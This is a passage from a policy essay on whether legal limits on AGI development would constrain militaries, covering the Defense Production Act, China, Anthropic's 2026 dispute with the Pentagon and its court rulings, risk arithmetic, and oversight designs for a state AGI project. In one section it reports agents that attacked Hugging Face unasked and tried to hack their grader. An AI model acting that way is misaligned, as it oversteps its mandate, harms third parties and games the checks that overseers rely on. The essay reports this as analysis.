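The Defense Production Act could also weaken a limit on AI development, because it protects companies from damages or penalties for what they do to comply with an order under it. If a president ordered a training run above a legal cap, the company might claim this protection. A state cap would give way to a valid federal order even without it. Congress could prevent the problem for a federal cap by stating in the law that the cap also applies to training ordered under the Act.

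### Companies and the state in China

Chinese law gives companies much less room to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the authorities to requisition civilian property. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Communist Party tries to make civilian research and industry serve the armed forces. Large companies have Party committees. Chinese courts are unlikely to overrule the leadership the way the US Supreme Court overruled President Truman.

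But the PLA also relies on private suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 of its 2020 contracts for AI equipment. Most of the suppliers they identified were private technology companies founded after 2010 rather than state-owned arms makers. The PLA can also use some leading models without asking permission, since companies such as DeepSeek publish theirs for download.

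A legal duty to help does not give China more chips. China had about 15% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' data, compared with 75% for the United States, and American export controls restrict which chips its companies can buy. Michael put the American lead in AI at six to twelve months. If the PLA took over every private AGI project in China, it would gain their staff and machines but face the same chip shortage.

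Party control could also make a limit easier to impose. Xi Jinping leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, so he could bind companies and the military with a single decision. The leadership has shown that it will restrain technology companies, as when it halted the payments company Ant Group's stock-market listing in 2020. A Chinese limit that exempted the military would therefore reflect a political choice rather than a lack of legal power.

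### Two readings of dependence

Arguably, a limit on companies also limits a military that depends on them, at least until the state builds its own organisation. xAI took two years to approach the frontier, which is a rough guide to the minimum delay because xAI had the advantages of open recruitment and a founder willing to spend billions.

On the other reading, civil regulation would not constrain a military that depends on private developers, because a state that wants AGI will exempt the companies that work for it or absorb them. The government that sets limits on AI development also signs the military's contracts. Trump's administration has asked for its own AI infrastructure and opposes most AI regulation, so it would be unlikely to let a cap keep better models from the Pentagon.

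On both readings, the Pentagon needs the companies today. They differ over what a government would do once its own limit began to harm its interests, which depends partly on why it adopted the limit. Legislators who feared that nobody could control AGI would have a reason to stop the military as well. If legislators mainly objected to private companies owning something so powerful, a state project would be the natural next step.

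If a proposed limit explicitly covered government contracts and orders under the Defense Production Act, that would be early evidence for the hopeful reading. If it didn't mention them, that would support the pessimistic one. If Congress funded the Pentagon's training core and the Pentagon started to recruit people who had run very large training runs, the Pentagon would be preparing to do without the companies. If it only bought more chips to run commercial models, it would still depend on the companies. It would also matter whether contracts gave the Pentagon its own copies of models and the right to train them further, or only access that a company could withdraw.

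If training keeps getting cheaper, a limit on private developers becomes less likely to constrain a military, because the military could eventually use its own computers to catch up with companies that the limit had stopped from advancing.

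## Whether a company's conditions bind a military customer

When armed forces buy AI from a private developer, the developer can try to set conditions on how they use it. Anthropic set two such conditions for the Pentagon, and in 2026 the two sides fought over them in public and in court. Because of the lawsuits, outsiders know far more about this dispute than about most military contracts.

### A contract with two exclusions

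American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputes. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which in practice means fully autonomous weapons.

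Anthropic could not enforce either exclusion. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an officer had used Claude to compile files on millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak. It had more leverage over later versions, because engineers can't update a finished model like ordinary software and have to train a replacement.

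The exclusions did not seem to trouble the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy, telling officials in a memorandum to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

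Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael by email from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.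 The threats were hard to reconcile, because the second implied that the Pentagon needed a product the first implied was too dangerous to use. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

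Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it, so the dispute did not test whether the Defense Production Act can force an AI company to drop its conditions.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. The statutes use similar words, and the cases turned partly on the differences.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
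| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
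| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress had passed the law to protect military networks from attack, and the Pentagon's instructions referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered, so by the time of the ruling the government had largely abandoned this claim and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

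Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had complained in his memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance". Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment on social media before officials began the formal process. Hegseth also had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers, and her March injunction had not required it to keep using Claude.

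The D.C. Circuit took a broader view of what counts as a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to The National Law Review, the majority read section 4713 as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motive. Katsas therefore did not need to reject Lin's finding that Anthropic had acted in good faith. He also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. The Pentagon had not followed the required procedures before it acted, but the majority considered this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

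The majority's reasoning does not fully fit the dispute, because the two sides had fought over contract terms rather than training. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the court answered that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. In the California case, the government relied on an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. But the agency was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

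On retaliation, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years without punishing the company for its advocacy of AI safety. The two courts' findings are partly compatible because they reviewed different measures. Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, both of which went much further than the Pentagon needed to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which officials could plausibly have ordered because of the contract term alone. But Lin found the equivalent designation under section 3252 retaliatory too, so the courts still disagree about why Hegseth acted.

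Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In section 4713, the words "otherwise manipulate" come at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and she would have limited them to similarly subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review extends this concern to software companies that can cut off customers who don't pay. They could also count as risks, since they could deny the government access to their products.

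On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches almost every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November, the government replied that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

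Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears it, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures.

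### Who should decide how a military uses AI

One argument for the government's side is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war. The institute, a think tank allied with Trump, adds that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. If every supplier set its own conditions, what an army could do would depend partly on whose software it had installed. Michael claimed that Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call it in real time for permission to make an exception. With a missile incoming, there would be little time for such a call. Katsas agreed that it is for the president and the secretary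 of war to balance such risks.

Anthropic's case begins with a company's ordinary freedom to decline a sale. A developer may also know better than its customer how its product fails, much as an engineer can refuse to approve a bridge for tanks because it might not hold them. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His argument about surveillance concerns what the government ought to do rather than whether Claude works. If the law has not caught up with AI, a company can have good reason not to assist with a lawful use.

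A government can claim the right to decide how it fights, and a supplier can claim the right to refuse to take part, without conflict as long as the government can buy elsewhere. Lin accepted both claims. The parties disagreed about what the government may do to a company that refuses. Losing a contract is a normal business risk, but a penalty that frightens away a company's other customers makes refusing much harder.

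The government's argument about testing also helps Anthropic. The Pentagon evaluates each model before using it, so it could in principle judge whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons. But its lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. They meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it is at least as good a reason not to let such a model choose whom to kill.

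### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater". On 8 July, OpenAI published its principles for national-security work and said its contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

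As written, these limits cover everything Anthropic wanted and add a third restriction. They are hard to reconcile with a policy that every contract must allow any lawful use. The Pentagon may have made an exception for OpenAI, or the limits may only restate what the law and the Pentagon's own rules already forbid. The wording is also ambiguous. A model that picks out vehicles in a drone's video might not be "directing" a weapon, even if the drone then attacks one of them. How much the limits restrain the Pentagon depends on who decides whether a use breaks them and what OpenAI may do if one does.

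If OpenAI's limits restrict the Pentagon more than existing rules do, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. That would support Lin's view that it punished Anthropic for its public criticism. If the limits only restate existing rules, OpenAI in effect accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused.

Less is public about the Pentagon's other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. His January policy applies to them too, so Google, SpaceX and the other companies that agreed in 2026 to supply classified networks presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause.

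### What the refusal changed

The refusal mainly changed who supplied the Pentagon. The department moved most of its classified work to other companies' models and kept using AI in the war with Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" there and said that humans made the final decisions. The undisputed facts don't show that the Pentagon had a specific plan to use Claude for mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth was defending the right to decide on such uses, so Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented any operations.

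The Pentagon took more than six months to replace a model that Hegseth himself admired. In April, three D.C. Circuit judges cited the fighting as a reason not to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

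More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's measures meant for them, and the company feared that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Yet the D.C. Circuit noted reports that investors had since valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion. A developer with many civilian customers can survive a dispute with the Pentagon, but a smaller firm that depended on defence contracts probably could not. Trade associations told Lin that their members now feared similar treatment.

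The government still did some work with Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity. News outlets reported that month that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. By December Anthropic was offering a newer version to security teams across the American public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Participants in an earlier trial said they had found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months.

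Anthropic sets conditions for Mythos too, requiring teams to pass its checks before using the model. Agencies may be more willing to accept such conditions when they badly want the product, or when the conditions don't affect how the military fights. But the government would also have its strongest reason to use the Defense Production Act if nobody could replace the supplier.

### From a contract to a legal limit on development

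Anthropic's exclusions limited only how its own customers could use its models. The Pentagon avoided them by switching suppliers, which would not work against a cap on training compute that covered every American developer.

A cap would also be easier to enforce than Anthropic's contract. A cap applies while the developer is still training the model, on computers that a civilian regulator could inspect. The contract's two exclusions covered what soldiers and intelligence officers did with Claude after delivery, on networks that Anthropic could not see, so the company had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

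A clause permitting "any lawful use" still limits the military to what the law allows. Hegseth objected to a company's terms of service, but he claimed only the right to use Claude within the law. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, the clause would no longer permit it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses. A company that wants limits has a reason to prefer a statute to a contract, because its competitors would have to obey the statute too.

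The D.C. Circuit's ruling has little direct bearing on a development limit. It allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier for building restrictions into a product, but not to order a company to train a more capable model. A developer that stayed below a legal cap would also not obviously be "manipulating" anything.

The administration's reaction is more worrying for supporters of such a limit. Anthropic had agreed to almost everything the Pentagon asked for, but Hegseth still accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A government that reacted this way to two narrow exclusions would probably fight a limit on development too. The majority's deference to Hegseth also resembles the Supreme Court's deference to the Navy in *Winter*. If a development limit contained a phrase as loose as "otherwise manipulate", officials could argue that national security required them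 to read it in their favour, and some judges would agree.

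## What follows for regulating private AGI projects

Suppose the sceptics are right about armed forces, and no military will obey a limit on AGI development. Governments still have to decide what to do about companies, and people who grant this much can draw at least five conclusions about regulating them:

1. It is futile, because someone will build AGI anyway.
2. It is harmful, because AGI development moves into secret state projects.
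3. It is still worth doing, because it buys time and leaves fewer builders.
4. It prepares for a treaty, because inspectors will need chip registers, audits and incident reports.
5. It makes sense only if it covers the state from the start.

### Whether limiting companies is futile

Regulating private AGI projects looks most futile if AGI would be catastrophic whoever built it, because one military project would then be enough to cause the catastrophe. Yudkowsky holds a view close to this, which is why his proposed ban has no exceptions. If the outcome is less certain, each private project that a law prevents is one less chance of disaster. Limiting companies would also delay AGI unless the military would finish about as soon as they would have, which is doubtful while it depends on them for models, chips and staff.

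Regulation also has to bind companies to be useful, and events in 2026 suggest that it can. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures controlled access to finished models rather than training, but they show that the US government can hold back the leading companies when it wants to.

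However, delaying AGI would also delay its medical benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. People who think an AGI disaster is likely would value a few more years before it, but those who think it unlikely could see a limit that only postpones AGI as worse than no limit, because patients would die waiting for cures.

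### Counting the risk of each project

The claim that regulation is harmful can be tested with some arithmetic. Suppose five companies and one state project are trying to build AGI. Each company has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, such as losing control of its system, and the state project has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.95^5 × 0.9), or about 30%.

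If a law bars the companies and the state carries on as before, the risk falls to 10%. The law does harm only if it raises the state project's own risk from 10% to more than about 30%. Projects in other countries don't change this threshold as long as the law doesn't affect them, because they reduce the chance of avoiding disaster by the same factor with or without the law.

The numbers are invented, and the threshold moves a lot with the assumptions:

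| Assumption | The law does harm if the state project's risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original example | 30% |
| Only two companies are in the race | 19% |
| Each company's risk is 1% rather than 5% | 14% |
| The state starts a project only because the law stops the companies | 23% |
| The companies would fail only if the state project failed too | 10% |
| The first AGI stops every other project, and a company would be first | 5% |

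Sceptics who fear that AGI will move from companies to the state are thinking of something like the 23% case. Even in that case, the law cuts the risk by more than half if the state project's risk stays at 10%.

The last two cases are more troubling for supporters of regulation. If all the projects share one flaw, removing five of them achieves nothing. There is some evidence of shared flaws. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Companies that use similar methods probably fail in similar ways, so the true total may be well below 30%. But a shared weakness need not cause a disaster in every project, so each additional project still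 adds risk.

If the first AGI ends the race, the number of projects matters much less than who wins. In the example, a law that replaces a company's 5% risk with the state's 10% makes things worse. This is the best argument that regulating private projects does harm, and it fits the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which only the winner's safety counts. The argument holds only if the winner, or a government behind it, stops everyone else. A company that built AGI and only sold it would leave its rivals free to finish their own.

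In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei rejects this view of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how developers build their systems and how societies govern them. Regulation could then make companies safer instead of barring them. If rules halved each company's risk to 2.5%, the total risk in the original example would fall from 30% to 21%. Barring the companies would reduce the risk more, but regulating them would give the state less reason to start or expand its own project.

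### What could make a state project more dangerous

The state project's risk would triple if just two separate changes, most obviously secrecy and haste, each multiplied it by 1.75.

Secrecy keeps out people who might notice a mistake. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings so other developers could learn from them. If the agents had belonged to a classified project, Hugging Face might have blamed a foreign government, and the project's staff couldn't have consulted anyone outside. Secrecy also makes it easier for managers to ignore warnings, because researchers who disagree can't appeal to the public or easily move to a rival.

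How much a military rushes depends on what its leaders believe about other countries. A military that expects to lose the race to China will be reluctant to stop for six months of tests. If its project violates a treaty, it will also want to finish before inspectors discover the work. A covert project is therefore likely to be less careful than an open one run by the same people.

Other factors would reduce the risk. A state project without domestic competitors would not have to release a product before a rival company does. It could also be better protected from theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing their models. Every stolen copy gives another group the chance to cause a disaster. If a theft from the companies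 created one more project with a 10% risk, the original 30% total would rise to 37%.

### State control of AGI

These points bear on whether a state should control AGI at all, openly or in secret. The main argument for control is that it limits the spread of dangerous systems. A government could put the work in one place, guard it, and stop others from repeating it. A government also has no investors expecting a profit. Governments controlled nuclear technology for similar reasons and slowed its spread, though a model is much easier to copy than a reactor.

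Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the US government might run such a project, without taking a position on whether it should. One clear advantage she sees over companies is that a single project could have one set of thresholds for pausing. Companies' safety policies promise to stop at certain levels of danger, but competition weakens these promises. Anthropic's policy, for example, explicitly let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful rival got ahead.

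Her design would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. The technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe, at several points, including before training and before staff began to use a new model for research. The project could continue only if a supermajority of its board agreed.

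The board would be a civilian-led group of technical experts, and Congress would have to give it binding authority. This goes further than the closest precedents for a government research project. In 1945 a panel of four physicists could only advise the committee that considered the use of the atomic bomb. The board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities today can require the Department of Energy to respond to its recommendations, but not to follow them. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes an internal audit team, a separate team to estimate risks, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, which is hard to prove about a system nobody has built before. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

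She expects that researchers will often be unable to make the required safety case, since nobody yet knows how to write a full one for systems much more advanced than today's. They would then have to pause. She notes that developers of American nuclear reactors must show that a design would have less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. The 10% risk in the example is far higher than any civilian regulator accepts.

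These safeguards would address many of the worries about secrecy and haste, but they suit an openly authorised national project. A military that hides its work or ignores limits, as the sceptics predict, would be very unlikely to ask Congress for a board that could stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that even in an open project, fear of foreign rivals could tempt leaders to accept some risk of catastrophe, and that concern about competitiveness might influence the board too.

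The other major argument against state control is that it concentrates power. Katzke and Futerman warned that the people in charge of a superintelligence project could use it against their own country. A company's leaders might do this too, but a state project would combine AGI with the army, the police and the intelligence services. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical questions but otherwise leaves this danger outside the scope of her paper. She points out that a handful of companies already hold much of the power over AI. In the original example, the benefit of barring the companies disappears if the state project adds a 23% chance of a seizure of power, assuming that a seizure would be as bad as losing control of AGI and that the companies posed no such risk.

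State control could also make the race between countries more hostile. China might more easily tolerate a company building AGI to sell to customers, including foreign ones, than a military building it to prepare for conflict. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan from the beginning how to use a decisive lead without violence, while leaving its adversaries sovereign. She admits that this may be impossible, in which case the United States should turn to diplomacy instead.

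State control looks better to people who mainly fear theft and many careless builders, and worse to people who mainly fear tyranny or war. The same calculation can't settle both concerns, because the second group worries about what happens if the project succeeds.

### How much time a limit would buy

Supporters of regulation who accept that a military will eventually build AGI still expect it to take longer without private AGI companies. How much longer depends on whether the military has to create its own organisation or can take over a company's.

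Suppose the companies would build AGI in three years if nobody stopped them. A law stops them, and a military needs some time to reach the point where they left off. It then covers the remaining three years of work at its own pace. If it needed two years to catch up, roughly what xAI took to approach the frontier, and then worked half as fast as the companies, AGI would arrive after 2 + 3/0.5 = 8 years. Other assumptions give very different delays:

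| What the military does | Time to catch up | Pace afterwards, compared with the companies | AGI arrives after | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds its own organisation, with weak staff | 2 years | Half as fast | 8 years | 5 years later |
| Builds its own organisation, with strong staff | 2 years | The same | 5 years | 2 years later |
| Takes over the companies, but many staff leave | 6 months | 80% as fast | 4 years 3 months | 15 months later |
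| Takes over the companies and combines their chips and staff | 6 months | 1.5 times as fast | 2 years 6 months | 6 months sooner |

The last case is the best objection to the claim that regulation delays AGI. The companies currently divide their chips and researchers among competing projects that repeat much of the same work. If a government merged the projects and the result was more than 20% faster than the companies had been, a limit on private AGI projects would make AGI arrive sooner, and the public would no longer be able to see the work.

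A combined project might not reach that speed. Rules on classified work would keep teams from talking to each other, many foreign researchers couldn't get a clearance, and some people would resign. But the government could obtain chips more easily than it could recruit staff. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much computing power that nobody outside the state project could train a frontier model. This would effectively ban private AGI projects without nationalising any company. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

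The wording of a limit therefore affects the delay. A cap that also forbids companies from training larger models for the government leaves the military to build its own organisation, whereas a rule that forbids only commercial AGI makes a takeover the natural response, because the companies would have spare chips and staff.

Slowing AI development is useful only if people use the extra time well. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show how dangerous systems would behave. He now believes that another year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers can study such behaviour directly. A halt to training would let that research continue on existing models, but it would also prevent researchers from studying newer ones that might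 fail in new ways.

The delay would also use up some of the American lead over China, which Emil Michael put at six to twelve months. If the United States slowed down alone, two years would be more than enough for China to pass it. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and preventing the theft and copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If these measures held China back by another year, they would offset about a year of American delay, but they would make it harder to persuade China to slow down voluntarily.

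### Preparing for a treaty

Limiting companies could help even if militaries refuse to comply now, because it would produce tools for a later treaty. Governments might change their minds after a serious accident, and they would then quickly need a way to verify compliance. If officials had already registered most chips and trained auditors, they could begin checking within weeks instead of years.

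Civil rules could supply several parts of the system. Inspectors could use a chip register to decide where to look. Incident reports would help governments agree on what counts as a dangerous failure and give them practice in sharing warnings. Audits would train people who know how a large AI project works from the inside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such audits as rigorous third-party checks of developers' safety and security claims, with deep but secure access to non-public information. It recommends private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly so that the system doesn't depend on governments having all the necessary expertise.

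Nuclear inspection provides a precedent for AI registers. States keep accounts of their own nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks them. Without these national records, its inspectors would have to begin by searching whole countries. But the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty exclude their military material from these inspections, and AI registers could have the same gap. If an American register left out the Pentagon's chips, China would learn little about the projects it had most reason to fear.

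Auditing is also harder when the party being audited is a hostile state. A company that hires an auditor usually wants to pass the audit and keeps working with the auditor afterwards. A military hiding a project would show inspectors false records and deny them access, so methods that work on willing companies might fail. Private auditors may also lack security clearances. Hastings-Woodhouse would address part of this by having a national laboratory develop verification technology outside the secret AGI project. The laboratory's staff would need less strict clearances and could work with other countries. Such a laboratory could also test its methods against people trying to cheat, which ordinary company audits would not do.

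A civil system would solve the easier part of verification. It would help regulate companies even if governments never agreed to inspect military sites, and it would leave less work to do if they later did.

### Covering the state from the start

People who want limits to cover the state from the start fear that a military exemption would be permanent. Once a military has a large AI programme, staff, contractors and members of Congress will want to protect it. The Pentagon now relies on companies for its models, so a limit that included it would mostly prevent future projects rather than close existing ones. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues puts defence ministries under the same cap as companies.

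Including militaries in the law would change what they could do even if they didn't comply. An exempt project can request a public budget, advertise for staff and sign contracts with chip suppliers, while an illegal one, like a project that breaks a treaty, has to stay small or move slowly. Staff on an illegal project would also know they were breaking the law, so someone who reported it would be exposing a crime rather than betraying a legitimate programme.

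In practice, demanding that the law cover the military could prevent it from passing at all. Voters seem to want more regulation. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% preferred stricter AI guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. But they may be less willing to limit their own armed forces, and legislators can expect the Pentagon to oppose such limits. In the original example, a law on companies alone cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, and a law that also stopped the state project would cut it to zero. If legislators could pursue only one of these laws, the broader one would be the better choice only if it was at least two-thirds as likely to pass. If it had just an even chance of stopping the state project, it would have to be about four-fifths as likely to pass.

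A legislature could reduce this conflict by first capping all training by companies, including training under government contracts, and later extending the cap to the military's own computers. Companies would have an interest in the second step, since they wouldn't want to compete with a government that the cap didn't bind. But the legislature might never take that step. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that whether government involvement helps "depends on how (and how soon)" it happens. They complain that policymakers expect the technical experts to solve the problem while people in the industry expect regulation to do it. Postponing the military cap, the hardest part of the law, could also encourage legislators to leave the problem to others.

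### Whether the proposals of 2026 reach the military

In the second half of 2026, employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of development, the heads of several companies called for a slower pace, and President Trump signed a voluntary agreement with six technology companies. These texts show how far the debate about private developers has come to include the state.

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that no company or country can slow progress alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI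 developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, as people also do with states.

The statement does not exempt militaries, but it also proposes no limits that they could be exempted from. The employees wrote about progress across the whole frontier, which would include a state project if it were advanced enough. Whether the tools would apply to such a project would depend on the governments that developed the tools.

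In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company should give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries should then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei considers this step considerably harder than the others, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

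The first two steps apply to companies, so they would not cover a defence ministry that trained its own model. They would still reach some military AI indirectly, because Amodei wants evaluators to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. Evaluators could therefore check a model that a company later adapted for the Pentagon, though they would probably need clearances to keep checking it on a classified network. Only the third step could cover a state's own project, and only if governments chose to include their militaries.

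In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He says Anthropic has long supported required risk assessments for "commercially released models". A model that a laboratory built for one ministry might not count as commercially released. Amodei also says pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build it first. A government could use the same reasoning to exempt its own military.

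Critics have asked whether companies should be leading this debate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race might benefit the leading company. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, only the companies, and perhaps the government, would have access to the most capable models.

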